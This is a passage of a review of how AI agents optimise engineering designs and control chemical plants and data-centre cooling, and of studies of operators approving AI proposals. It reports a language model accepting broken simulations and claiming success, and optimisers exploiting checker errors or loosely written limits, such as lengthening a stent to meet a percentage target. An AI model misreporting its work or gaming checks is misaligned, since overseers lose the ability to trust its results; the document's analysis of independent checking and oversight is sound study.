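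In one example, the agents designed the column of a machine tool. It had to weigh no more than 1.70 tonnes and deform by less than 25 micrometres under a load of 3 kilonewtons. The first simulation gave 30.79 micrometres, 23% over the deformation limit. The optimiser was meant to correct this. The paper reports that the agents wrote a complete optimisation program and automated 82% of the simulation work, but it doesn't give the deformation of the final column, so it doesn't establish that the column met the limit.

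The agents also had trouble selecting the surfaces where loads and supports act, and people had to help. A mistake there is hard to notice because the simulation runs normally and produces believable stresses for a load the part will never carry.

Mashak and Schrum (2026), in *Agentic Optimization*, gave the language model a less direct role in the design. Their agent reads a description of the problem, picks one of four established search algorithms, and decides how many candidates the algorithm keeps at a time, how many designs to evaluate and how to treat the constraints. It never proposes design values itself. The engineering test problems were a car body in a side impact, an actuator, a power grid and a rocket injector.

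Averaged over these problems, three of the five language models did at least as well as every algorithm did with its standard settings. The settings seem to have mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. On the car and the grid, Qwen 3.5 picked the algorithm that already did best with standard settings, and got better results from it by changing the settings. Mashak and Schrum think this is most likely because Qwen usually kept 50 candidates instead of 100, which allowed twice as many generations for the same number of evaluations. An engineer might have matched these results by tuning the standard algorithms.

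| System | What the language model decides | Designs evaluated per run |
|---|---|---|
| Stent agent in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* | The values of the design | 14 |
| MDO agent of Guo and colleagues | The CAD model, most of the simulation set-up and the optimiser | Not stated |
| Agent of Mashak and Schrum | The search algorithm and its settings | 5,000, or 50,000 for the power grid |

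An agent that only configures the search cannot put a bad dimension directly into the design. The software in *Agentic Optimization* also rejects unknown algorithms and out-of-range settings before anything runs. But the agent can still weaken the requirements, because it chooses how the search handles constraints. It can prevent the search from generating designs that break a constraint or give those designs the worst possible score, but it can also apply only a mild penalty or leave the constraints out.

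The mild penalty is a quarter of the relative violation, so the machine-tool column, at 23% over its limit, would lose about 0.06 from its score and stay in the search. Keeping such designs can be sensible, because changing a bad design may lead to a good one. But the search can then end on a design that breaks a limit, so the final design needs to be tested against the original constraints by a program that the agent cannot configure.

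### High scores for the wrong design

Even a checker that the AI cannot alter may reward the wrong thing. In Tosca's run on the stent, the target was the peak stress on the surfaces that Tosca could move, and the run cut this stress by 39%. But strain built up in neighbouring patches that Tosca was not allowed to move, and the worst spot reached about 2.7 times the highest strain for which the researchers had material data. Beyond that highest strain, the simulated metal stretches further without any rise in stress, so a stress target doesn't capture the extra strain. A separate program revealed the problem by scoring the strain in all the crowns.

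Setting a limit as a percentage can also mislead. In early tests, when a language model was told that the part was a stent, two of its three proposals made the stent longer. A longer stent that shortens by the same amount loses a smaller percentage of its length. For example, a loss of 1.33 mm is 3.4% of a 38.7 mm stent but 3.2% of a 41 mm one. The patient would be no better off, so the researchers wrote the limit on shortening in millimetres.

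The most basic errors came when language models had to write the simulation themselves. The task was to shape a bar so that it strains as little as possible when pulled, and the best answer was already known. Five of the six models set up a correct study in 10 of their 11 sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, managed it in one of nine. In three others, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured something else, and reported success. One simulation used a material that could not deform permanently, one had no pulling force, so any bar would have passed, and one had no strain. Because of these errors, the researchers wrote and checked the stent simulation themselves.

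### Why a large search strains the checker

A wrong target or a missing load affects every design in a search. Other errors affect only a few, for instance when the mesh happens to be too coarse at one corner. These matter more as the search grows. If a checker wrongly passes an unacceptable design with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n unacceptable designs passes is

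1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a check wrongly passes 1% of unacceptable designs, the chance that at least one of 200 such designs passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and on average two will pass. The stent agent could try at most 14 designs, and if all of them were unacceptable, the chance would be 13%. If half of the 5,000 designs in one of Mashak and Schrum's runs were unacceptable, about 25 would wrongly pass.

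Errors in a real search are rarely independent, because similar designs tend to share them. False passes therefore occur in groups, and the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives. But a search also moves towards high scores, including those that are high because of an error. If a coarse mesh makes sharp corners look strong, the search will produce more sharp corners. An error rate of 1% measured on ordinary designs could then be far too low for the designs the search produces.

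Picking the design with the best score also favours designs whose scores were improved by simulation errors. The stent researchers made the struts of four designs 0.001 mm thinner, which should have had almost no effect, and ran new simulations. All four scored worse, by 0.0008 to 0.0031, and one no longer met the shortening limit. Random errors alone should have made some of the designs score better, but each had originally scored best in its group, partly because of errors in its favour.

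The effect grows slowly as more designs are tested. The scores in that study had a random scatter of about 0.0015. If 14 designs were equally good and their errors followed a normal distribution, the top-scoring one would appear about 0.0026 better than it was. With 200 designs, it would appear about 0.0041 better. The stent's overall improvement was 0.052, so luck cannot explain it. However, a 2% gain over the original score of 0.160 would be only 0.0032, which could be due to luck alone.

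### Checking the selected design again

Engineers can reduce these risks by checking the selected design with a second test that doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If the second test wrongly passes one in ten of the bad designs that passed the first, the chance that any of the 200 passes both is 18%, compared with 87% for the first test alone. If both tests make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 87%.

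A simulation with a finer mesh catches errors caused by a coarse one. Tosca's model of the plate had 16 elements along a quarter of the hole, and its best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals (MPa). With 96 elements, the same design had a peak of 109.4 MPa, because the optimiser had made a sharp step in the edge that the coarse mesh could not resolve. If the requirement had been a peak below 100 MPa, the design would have passed the first simulation and failed the second. On the crown, a 4.8% gain from one conventional search shrank to 0.4% on a finer mesh. But a finer mesh doesn't correct a wrong load or wrong material data, and it would not have made up for the lack of a pull test on the bar.

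A second solver, a different program for the same calculation, catches programming errors. The researchers had one for the plate, and its results on all 15 of Tosca's meshes matched the first solver's to better than one part in ten million. Both programs gave a stress of 95.5 MPa for the best design, which was 13% too low because they used the same coarse mesh. For an independent result, a second engineer would have to build the mesh and choose the loads and supports from the original requirements.

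A simulation with more physics can reveal drawbacks that the score leaves out. The fuller stent simulation confirmed that the new design was less strained, but it also showed that squeezing the stent onto the balloon took about 16% more force and that the tips of facing crowns touched. The two-hour simulation could not show the extra force because it leaves out the squeezing. The share of metal past the threshold for damage also rose, from 7.0% to 8.6%, because the new design spread the strain over more of the stent. A stent engineer would have to decide whether these drawbacks are acceptable.

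Engineers should keep the result of a second test out of the search. If they give it to the AI and ask for a better design, the result becomes part of the score, and the AI can exploit that test's errors too in the next round. They would then need another test that the AI has not seen.

A physical test can reveal errors that all the simulations share, such as wrong material data or a shape that a machine cannot cut accurately. But it covers only the parts and conditions tested. If one part in 100 has a serious flaw, a test of ten parts will miss it about 90% of the time. A test that expands a magnesium stent once does not show how strong the stent will be months later, when some of the metal has dissolved in the body.

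## What records from working plants show

Plants run for years through changing weather, varying feedstock and equipment wear, so a long record from a plant that uses AI settings covers conditions that a short test would miss. A few companies have published results from such plants. Most of the figures are for energy savings, and most come from the plant's owner or the software supplier.

### Advice that operators apply

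Evonik Oxeno, owned by the German company Evonik, makes chemicals from butene and other four-carbon hydrocarbons. It uses AI in advisory mode at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. According to Chemical Processing, its models combine more than a million precomputed simulations with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates. When the feed changes, the models generate recommended operating conditions within seconds, and operators review them before adjusting the plant.

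A million simulations can leave large gaps, because covering every combination of ten values for six inputs already takes a million, and a seventh input would raise that to ten million. Any error in the simulations also carries over to the models. Evonik says they agree closely with data from the plants, but the magazine gives no figure.

In October 2026, Evonik's researchers reported in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on a distillation process that separates 1-butene from its feed. Daily steam use was 6% lower on average after operators received a model-based dashboard in late 2024, and the product stayed within its specification.

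This is a measured result, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the AI. If the column also processed 6% less feed per day, for instance, total steam use could have fallen by about as much without better settings. Warmer weather, a cleaned heat exchanger, or operators paying more attention to steam once the dashboard displayed it could also have contributed. Chemical Processing doesn't give the length of the periods compared or any correction for such factors. A plant could separate these effects by showing the recommendations only on alternate weeks, with the rest of the dashboard unchanged.

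Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the models' results to the control system. The 6% would be a poor guide to how the automatic version performs, because it came from the models and the operators together. If operators had been rejecting one recommendation in ten for good reasons, the automatic version would apply those as well, unless a checker caught them.

A separate Evonik pilot in Singapore began more cautiously. Evonik and the process-plant AI supplier Imubit (2026) announced that the software would advise operators and engineers while the companies set up performance baselines and ways to measure the results. They plan to quantify trade-offs between throughput, yield, stability and energy cost, and will review the results before deciding on any further use. They don't mention counting rejected recommendations, which would be easy to do from the first day.

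### Controllers that act without approval

ENEOS Materials runs a distillation column in closed-loop mode at its Yokkaichi plant in Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level in the column steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. In 2022 a reinforcement-learning controller, developed with the control-system maker Yokogawa, took over adjusting the valves.

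The account of the project in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* comes from a talk by an ENEOS manager, Yoshiro Sakura, at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The companies proceeded in stages:

1. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it.
2. Engineers reviewed its actions and sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.
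3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. The controller then operated the valves itself, within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

In its first major test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of valve adjustments in that time. Over the following year, the controller used about 40% less steam than manual control. Sakura said that it had run for more than four years without "model-related problems".

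A plant's log can show whether anybody took over the valves in those 840 hours, but deciding whether a problem was "model-related" takes judgement. If a pump weakened and the controller responded badly, one engineer might blame the controller and another the pump.

The 40% is ENEOS's own figure, and the article doesn't explain how the company calculated it. ENEOS also chose this column because conventional control had not solved the problem and operators often had to intervene, and there is less to save on a column that already runs well.

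The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, owned by the oil company Aramco, is a larger and more hazardous case. Part of the plant washes natural gas with an amine solution, which absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Steam heats the solution to drive these gases out so the plant can reuse the solution. Several of Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning controllers now run this process together.

Yokogawa (2025) says that it trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, adds that the interlocks remained intact. Interlocks help prevent accidents, but their presence doesn't show how close to its limits the plant runs under AI control.

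Yokogawa initially reported 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use, around 5% lower electricity use, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the company announced these results, although its chief executive said they had exceeded expectations. Engineer Live gives the same percentages, but its article doesn't suggest that anyone measured them independently.

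Neither account gives the purity of the treated gas. Using less amine and steam saves money, but past some point it leaves more hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, in the product. An engineer assessing Fadhili would want the hydrogen sulphide readings from before and after the change, and how close they came to the permitted level. The reports on Evonik and ENEOS do state that the product met its specification.

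The two Fadhili accounts also differ on how well the controllers handle unexpected situations. Engineer Live says they can adapt to scenarios that were not explicitly part of their training. Yokogawa's own definition adds the qualifier "to a certain extent". The company could measure that extent by leaving some disturbances out of the training and then testing the controllers on them in the simulator, but its announcement includes no such result.

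### How Google moved from advice to direct control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. One group of networks predicted energy efficiency. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could reject settings expected to break an operating limit.

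The post first reports a reduction of "up to 40 percent" in cooling energy, but later makes a different claim, that the system could "consistently" achieve 40%. The evidence shown is a graph of one typical day at one site, with energy use dropping when the AI is switched on and rising when it is switched off. This rules out slow causes, such as a change of season, but a single day can't show the average reduction over a year.

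The saving is a much smaller share of total electricity use. Evans and Gao put it at 15% of the energy overhead, which is the energy a data centre uses beyond its computers. In a hypothetical data centre with 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, that would save 1.8 units out of 112, or 1.6% of the total.

Two years later, Google let the AI apply its settings directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had found its earlier recommendations useful but too much work to carry out. In the new system, cloud software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends its chosen settings back to the data centre.

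Google's system has eight safety mechanisms, two of which act before a setting reaches the equipment. The AI discards actions it has low confidence in, and two separate layers then check the chosen action, first against constraints the operators wrote and then against those in the local control system. While the AI is in control, the software monitors for violations and maintains constant communication between the cloud and the site. If a constraint is violated, the system switches smoothly to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes, and ordinary rules are ready to take over. Operators can override the AI at any time.

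The second layer of checking protects against a fault in the cloud software or a corrupted message. It offers less protection against a wrong limit if the engineers copied that limit into both lists. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local system refused a setting that the cloud had approved, which would show how much the second layer added to the first.

The improvement in cooling efficiency reportedly grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months, and this growth was attributed to more data. However, the graph plots a trailing twelve-month average, and the AI had been in direct control for less than twelve months. If the average included months without direct control, part of the rise could have come from those months dropping out of it.

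MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings from the earlier advisory system at around 40%. That is higher than the figure for direct control, but the two can't be compared directly because they have different baselines and Google deliberately kept direct control within a narrower range of conditions. Both figures are also too old to show how the system performs in 2026.

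### A field experiment in two buildings

The best-documented test of this method took place outside Google's own data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the building-management system. This evidence therefore also comes from developers, but they published much more of their method.

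Every five minutes, the AI chose values for 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps. It first generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 rules about the settings themselves. It then predicted the effect of each combination and discarded those expected to break any of 24 limits on measurements such as water temperature. The less certain a prediction was, the further it had to stay from the limit. Trane's system ran its own safety checks on the chosen settings and could change them.

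The AI and Trane's existing rule-based program ran on alternate days for about three months at each site. The researchers left out the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. This design addresses most of the doubts that apply to Evonik's figure. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned its program before the experiment, so the AI was measured against a better than usual baseline.

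The annual saving could still be different because the tests ran mainly between the hot and cold seasons, and the AI saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. In one of the experiments, the saving also grew over time, as it had in Google's data centres. The researchers offered three possible reasons: more data, software fixes during the test, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Software fixes and weather might also apply to the rise reported in 2018.

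In the experiment for which Luo and colleagues plot compliance, the AI kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's program did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. In other cases, the rules conflicted and left the AI with no permitted setting. Luo and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the AI saved energy "while satisfying system constraints".

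The researchers also found that Trane's program had taken actions the AI was not allowed to take, so they and Trane relaxed some of the AI's rules. A mistake in relaxing a rule might only make a shopping centre warm for an afternoon, but a chemical plant would have to put every such change through management of change.

Two features of the AI would cause difficulty in a hazardous plant. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, it favoured promising settings whose effects it was less sure of, to learn from them. These settings still had to pass the tests. The team also retrained the model daily on the latest data, so software that a manager approved on Monday would be slightly different by Tuesday. The manager would have to approve either each new version or a procedure for testing new versions automatically.

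The researchers tested whether each model responded correctly to changes in settings, for example whether it predicted that running too many chillers at low demand would waste energy. They did this because Trane's program had rarely varied some of its settings, and early models trained on its records predicted energy use from weather and demand while ignoring the settings altogether. The average error of these models looked acceptable, but they were useless for choosing a setting.

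The AI also learned to work around a sensor error. The water in a shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), but a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe. The AI learned that it could save energy by setting the chiller to 47 °F, because the pipe's sensor would still read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is right if the pipe's sensor was correct. If that sensor was reading low, the AI was saving energy by letting the water get warmer than the limit allowed.

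It is uncertain how far these results apply to Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as evidence for reinforcement learning, but as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It doesn't count the data centres unless a public first-hand source establishes that they used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the one that controlled cooling in the data centres, which supports the connection but doesn't give the details.

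### Comparing the reported savings

| Deployment | Who applied the changes | Reported saving | Compared with | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evonik Oxeno | Operators | 6% of daily steam | Before the dashboard | Paper by company researchers |
| ENEOS Materials | AI | About 40% of steam | Manual control | Company talk at the supplier's conference |
| Fadhili | AI | 10–15% of amine and steam | Not stated | Supplier's initial results |
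| Google, 2016 | AI advice, switched on and off | 40% of cooling energy | Advice switched off | Company post |
| Google, 2018 | AI | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling | Before AI control | Company post |
| Two buildings, 2022 | AI | 9% and 13% of cooling-plant energy | Trane's program on alternate days | Paper by the developers |

This table does not show that closed-loop mode saves more than advisory mode, because the processes, the baselines and the quality of the previous control all differ. The smallest closed-loop savings come from the most careful comparison, which was against a program that its makers had just tuned. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) likewise warns data-centre operators that published savings are not always comparable and may not indicate what they could achieve. Google's figure from 2016 is still the best-known benchmark.

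A plant would have to alternate the same AI between advice and direct control to find out what direct control adds. ENEOS partly did this, with six months of advice followed by automatic operation, but the published account includes no separate steam figure for those six months.

### The counts that companies leave out

Energy savings are evidence of a benefit, but to judge the risk, an outside assessor would need to know at least how many proposals the AI made, how many the checker rejected, how many times operators overrode the AI, and how many times a safety system shut the process down.

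None of the accounts of these deployments gives all four. Chemical Processing's report on Evonik gives none. Yokogawa says manual interventions fell at Fadhili but doesn't give the number before or after. Google's posts describe overrides and automatic switching to backup rules but not how often either happened. ENEOS has published one count, zero takeovers in 840 hours, but none for the four years since. Its account also omits how many recommendations operators rejected during the six-month review. That number would be good evidence of the AI's judgement because people assessed each recommendation before it could affect the column.

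Luo and colleagues come closest. They plot how often the AI met each limit and list the events that returned control to Trane's program: the AI violated a limit by more than the tolerated amount, it failed to produce any setting, or either company decided to switch it off. They don't count these events.

Readers need the number of proposals to interpret the other counts. If a checker refuses 50 proposals in a month, the refusal rate is 50% for an AI that made 100 proposals and about 0.6% for an AI that made one every five minutes, or 8,640 in 30 days. Few overrides can mean that the AI's settings were good or that operators had stopped checking them.

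The assessor also needs to know how many hours the AI was in control and why each interruption happened. If operators switch the AI off whenever the plant is disturbed, its record will cover only the calm hours. Any shutdown that follows will appear in the old controller's record, even if the AI's last setting helped cause it.

Plants already collect much of this information. A control system that accepts settings from an AI can log each one with the time, the check's result and any operator action. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep the details private, but monthly totals would reveal little about a process.

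### Why a record without reported harm is weak evidence

None of these accounts describes an injury, a leak or damaged equipment caused by an AI's setting. This is only modest evidence that such settings are safe, partly because companies choose which projects to publicise. A company that abandoned an AI controller because it performed badly would have little reason to present it at a conference.

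The records are also short compared with how rare serious accidents need to be. If events happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a time T is

e^(−rT),

where r is the average number of events per unit of time. For ENEOS's 35-day test, even a rate of one takeover every 12 days would have given a clean record about 5% of the time. For its four years without a model-related problem, the same is true of a rate of one problem every 16 months. The record makes higher rates than these unlikely, but it can't establish that serious problems are much rarer.

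A plant might need to show that a certain kind of accident happens less than once in 1,000 years. Supporting that claim at the same 5% level from operating experience alone would take about 3,000 years without such an accident, or four years without one at each of 750 similar columns. Nobody has such a record, so the case for safety has to rest mainly on the fixed limits and independent protection around the AI. The calculation also assumes that the AI stays the same, and daily retraining would break that assumption.

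Those protections make accidents less likely, but they can also keep the AI's mistakes out of accident counts. If an interlock stops a harmful setting ten times in a year, the plant has no injuries to report, but its engineers ought to study all ten events.

Even when harm occurs, the investigation may not trace it to the AI. Suppose an AI has raised the setpoint of the invented reactor from 80 to 87 °C. Weeks later a cooling pump falters, the temperature rises by 8 °C and the safety system shuts the reactor down at 95 °C. Investigators correctly attribute the shutdown to the pump. But with the old setpoint, the same fault would have raised the temperature only to 88 °C, and the reactor would have kept running. Investigators could discover this only by checking who or what had last changed the setpoint, and why the checker had accepted the change.

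## Studies of the people who approve the changes

In advisory mode, as at Evonik's sites, an operator decides whether each proposal reaches the plant. Official advice to keep a person involved is based on the assumption that this person will stop bad proposals. But operators can mistakenly accept a harmful proposal or refuse a good one. Companies that rely on operators need to know how often each mistake happens, but most control-room experiments have measured how quickly people respond when the AI's advice is right.

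### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They could read the plant's procedures on a screen, and 25 of them also received advice from an AI.

When the AI detected a fault, it displayed the cause, the likely consequences and the steps to take. A model built from the plant's physical equations produced a range for each setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³ per hour. A reinforcement-learning agent then suggested an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value fell outside the range, the software displayed only the range, so operators saw only exact values that had passed this simple check.

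The table shows how long participants took, on average, to switch the affected equipment to manual control after each fault.

| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control of a tank's nitrogen flow fails, and the pressure drops | 276 s | 107 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails, and the backup starts slowly | 267 s | 63 s |
| Cooling fault threatens to overheat the reactor | 190 s | 117 s |

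The first two differences are too large to be due to chance. In the third and hardest scenario, times varied so much between people that the difference could be due to chance.

According to the paper's abstract, the AI can reduce workload, but the evidence for this is thin. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not clearly differ between the groups, and only one of its six items, frustration, was lower with the AI. Heart rates were also slightly lower with the AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

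The researchers interrupted each run to ask participants about the plant's current state and what would happen next. The group with the AI scored lower on these questions, but the two groups gave similar ratings of their own awareness after each scenario.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports on four groups of 23 people, 92 in total, who used the same simulator. The first group had standard equipment. The second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI. Both papers compare 21 people with the AI and 21 without it on the same faults, so they probably share many participants, and it is safer to count them as one experiment than as two that agree.

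Adding the AI made people faster in the two simpler scenarios, and the consequences were milder in one of them. It did not clearly change the error rate in any scenario, but 21 people per group were probably too few to detect even a fall from 30% to 10%. In the reactor scenario, where alarms flooded the screen, filtering the alarms reduced errors compared with standard equipment, but adding the AI did not clearly reduce them further.

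Neither paper reports a test with deliberately wrong advice. The AI made one unplanned mistake when the main nitrogen supply failed. It first blamed a control valve, then corrected its diagnosis about ten seconds later. The experiment wasn't designed to measure whether anyone noticed the mistake.

### Air-separation, grid and nuclear operators

*Shadow operator* (2023) tested how operators respond to an algorithm's wrong decisions, in training for a plant that separates air into its component gases. The algorithm changed the plant's production rate, and the researchers programmed it to make mistakes at set times. Two operators had to take control from it quickly. The shortest delay between a mistake and a takeover was 114 seconds. The operator who had trained with the algorithm beforehand took over sooner, but with one person in each condition, the difference may have had nothing to do with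 training.

Part of the delay arose because a wrong decision takes a while to affect the process. An operator who approves proposals in advance doesn't have even this late sign of an error and has to find it in the proposal itself.

Research on electricity grids is at an earlier stage. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), from a US national laboratory, describes a test for operators who receive advice from a neural network on how to prepare for the loss of a piece of equipment. The test measures how long the operator takes, how much they change, and how far the grid's components end up outside their limits. Operators can often solve the same problem in several ways, so the test doesn't compare each decision with a single correct answer. The researchers tried it on one pilot participant, which is enough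 to find faults in the test but not to calculate an error rate.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools of this kind in a working grid control room. GridOptions offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and operators keep full control. A reviewer can compare the plans, although a faulty measurement could affect all of them. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) lists human oversight as a requirement for agents that run grid simulations, but only outlines a way to evaluate such agents.

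Mietkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which graduate students acting as nuclear plant operators made fewer errors and decided faster with a decision aid. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) argues that reviewers of nuclear safety documents who routinely see an AI's output before forming their own view will gradually review differently, in a way that is hard for them to notice. When the AI flags no problem, they may also take that as evidence that nothing is wrong. His argument is plausible, but none of these grid and nuclear studies reports how often operators accept deliberately wrong advice.

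### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. Researchers have measured its rate mainly in work other than approving parameter changes. To measure it properly, they need to know what a person would have decided without the AI.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) studies people who use AI to detect cyber-attacks on drones. It records each decision before and after the person sees the AI's advice. It then calculates how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. For example, if an operator correctly wants to refuse ten bad proposals but accepts four of them after reading the AI's advice, the second measure is 60%.

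In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants in a simulated manoeuvring task received advice on whether to turn left or right. They evidently did not follow it blindly, but they still followed it in 56.6% of trials when it was deliberately wrong, compared with 75.3% when it was correct.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them harmful, and the reviewer accepts and refuses advice at these rates. The reviewer would refuse about 22 of the harmful proposals and accept 28. They would also refuse about 235 of the 950 good ones, so only about one refusal in 12 would prevent harm. Harmful changes would make up 3.8% of those applied, compared with 5% without review. Plant operators may do much better or worse, but the example shows why a high number of refusals isn't good evidence of careful review.

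Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

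Of the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, or experts doing unfamiliar work. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work close to their real jobs, which suggests that people review more carefully when the result matters to them.

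The radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, so they don't fit that pattern. But no patient depended on their ratings, and they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A plant operator has more at stake, but may also have seen months of good advice before the first bad proposal. No experiment described here reproduces both conditions.

### Explanations, uncertainty and judging first

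A common proposal is to have the AI explain itself. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who could see more of how the aid worked followed its wrong advice in 60.6% of trials, compared with 51.3% for those who could not. The experiment gives no sign that transparency helped, but the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that transparency made things worse.

An explanation can help a reviewer only if it contains something to check. "This will improve efficiency" does not. If the explanation says "the reactor is at 80 °C and should peak at 87.9 °C", the operator can compare the first number with another thermometer and the second with another simulation. The operator still has to make the comparison, though, and a fluent explanation may make it seem unnecessary.

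Displaying the AI's uncertainty could direct attention to the proposals that need it most, if the AI is less certain when it is wrong. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, set up a randomised experiment on this question with simulated spacecraft faults. Each participant worked with an AI agent at two levels of explanation, and at the simpler level the agent rated the likelihood of each diagnosis only in qualitative terms. In a plant, a drifting sensor could produce false readings that look normal. The AI might then be confident in a wrong proposal, and the display would draw the operator's attention away from the proposal that most needed checking.

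Another idea is to ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 members of the public, who read witness statements and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. They also saw assessments attributed to a fictitious AI, which contradicted the statements in the last of three cases. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other half afterwards.

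In the case where the AI's advice was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. When the people who judged first then saw the advice and had to confirm or modify it, 43% gave the right answer. In the other group, 34% were right at that step, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong answer, but another 67 chose "medium" when the right answer was "high" or "low". An operator who doubts a proposal to raise a setpoint by 8 °C might similarly approve a rise of 4 °C, which feels cautious but may still be wrong.

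When the AI was right, 63% of participants who saw its advice first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it. This gap shows the value of good advice and doesn't mean that judging first does harm.

A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer statements, gave a similar result. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI indicated guilt, people who had seen the AI's output rated guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not.

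A plant could still benefit from recording the operator's first judgement. If it differed from the AI's, the software could send the proposal to a second person before the operator had a chance to change their mind.

| Study | Participants | Result with deliberately wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mietkiewicz and colleagues | 48, mostly students | Not tested |
| Amazu and colleagues | 92, mostly students | Not tested |
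| *Shadow operator* | 2 operators | Takeover after 114 seconds at the earliest |
| *Transparent systems, opaque results* | People in a simulated manoeuvring task | Followed in 56.6% of trials |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 20% to 46% of ratings correct, depending on experience |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 members of the public | 17% gave the AI's answer, 45% chose "medium" |

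### What engineers report about verification

TechTarget, a technology publisher, reports that a 2026 qualitative study of industrial AI adoption found many organisations struggling to verify what AI agents produce. The article doesn't name the study, but the description closely matches *Agentic AI in Industry* by Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026). The article is about factories and plants, but the paper's interviews were about software engineering.

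The researchers interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies. Seven companies used AI mainly as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. The four companies that gave agents limited tasks all required a person to verify the results. A company under safety regulation required two people for code reviews.

Participants said human review was the check they trusted, but also a bottleneck. Automatic tests found some faults in the code but couldn't confirm that it did what the engineers intended. Two participants said that for complex or specialised tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking the AI's version line by line. If an engineer needs an hour to check a proposed controller gain and 40 minutes to calculate one, the AI saves time only if the engineer skips part of the check.

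One of the companies was testing agents that assess the risks of malfunctions. A person judged only the final result, to avoid introducing human bias earlier in the process. But the experiment by Agudo and colleagues suggests that someone who first sees a finished assessment may find it harder to form an independent one.

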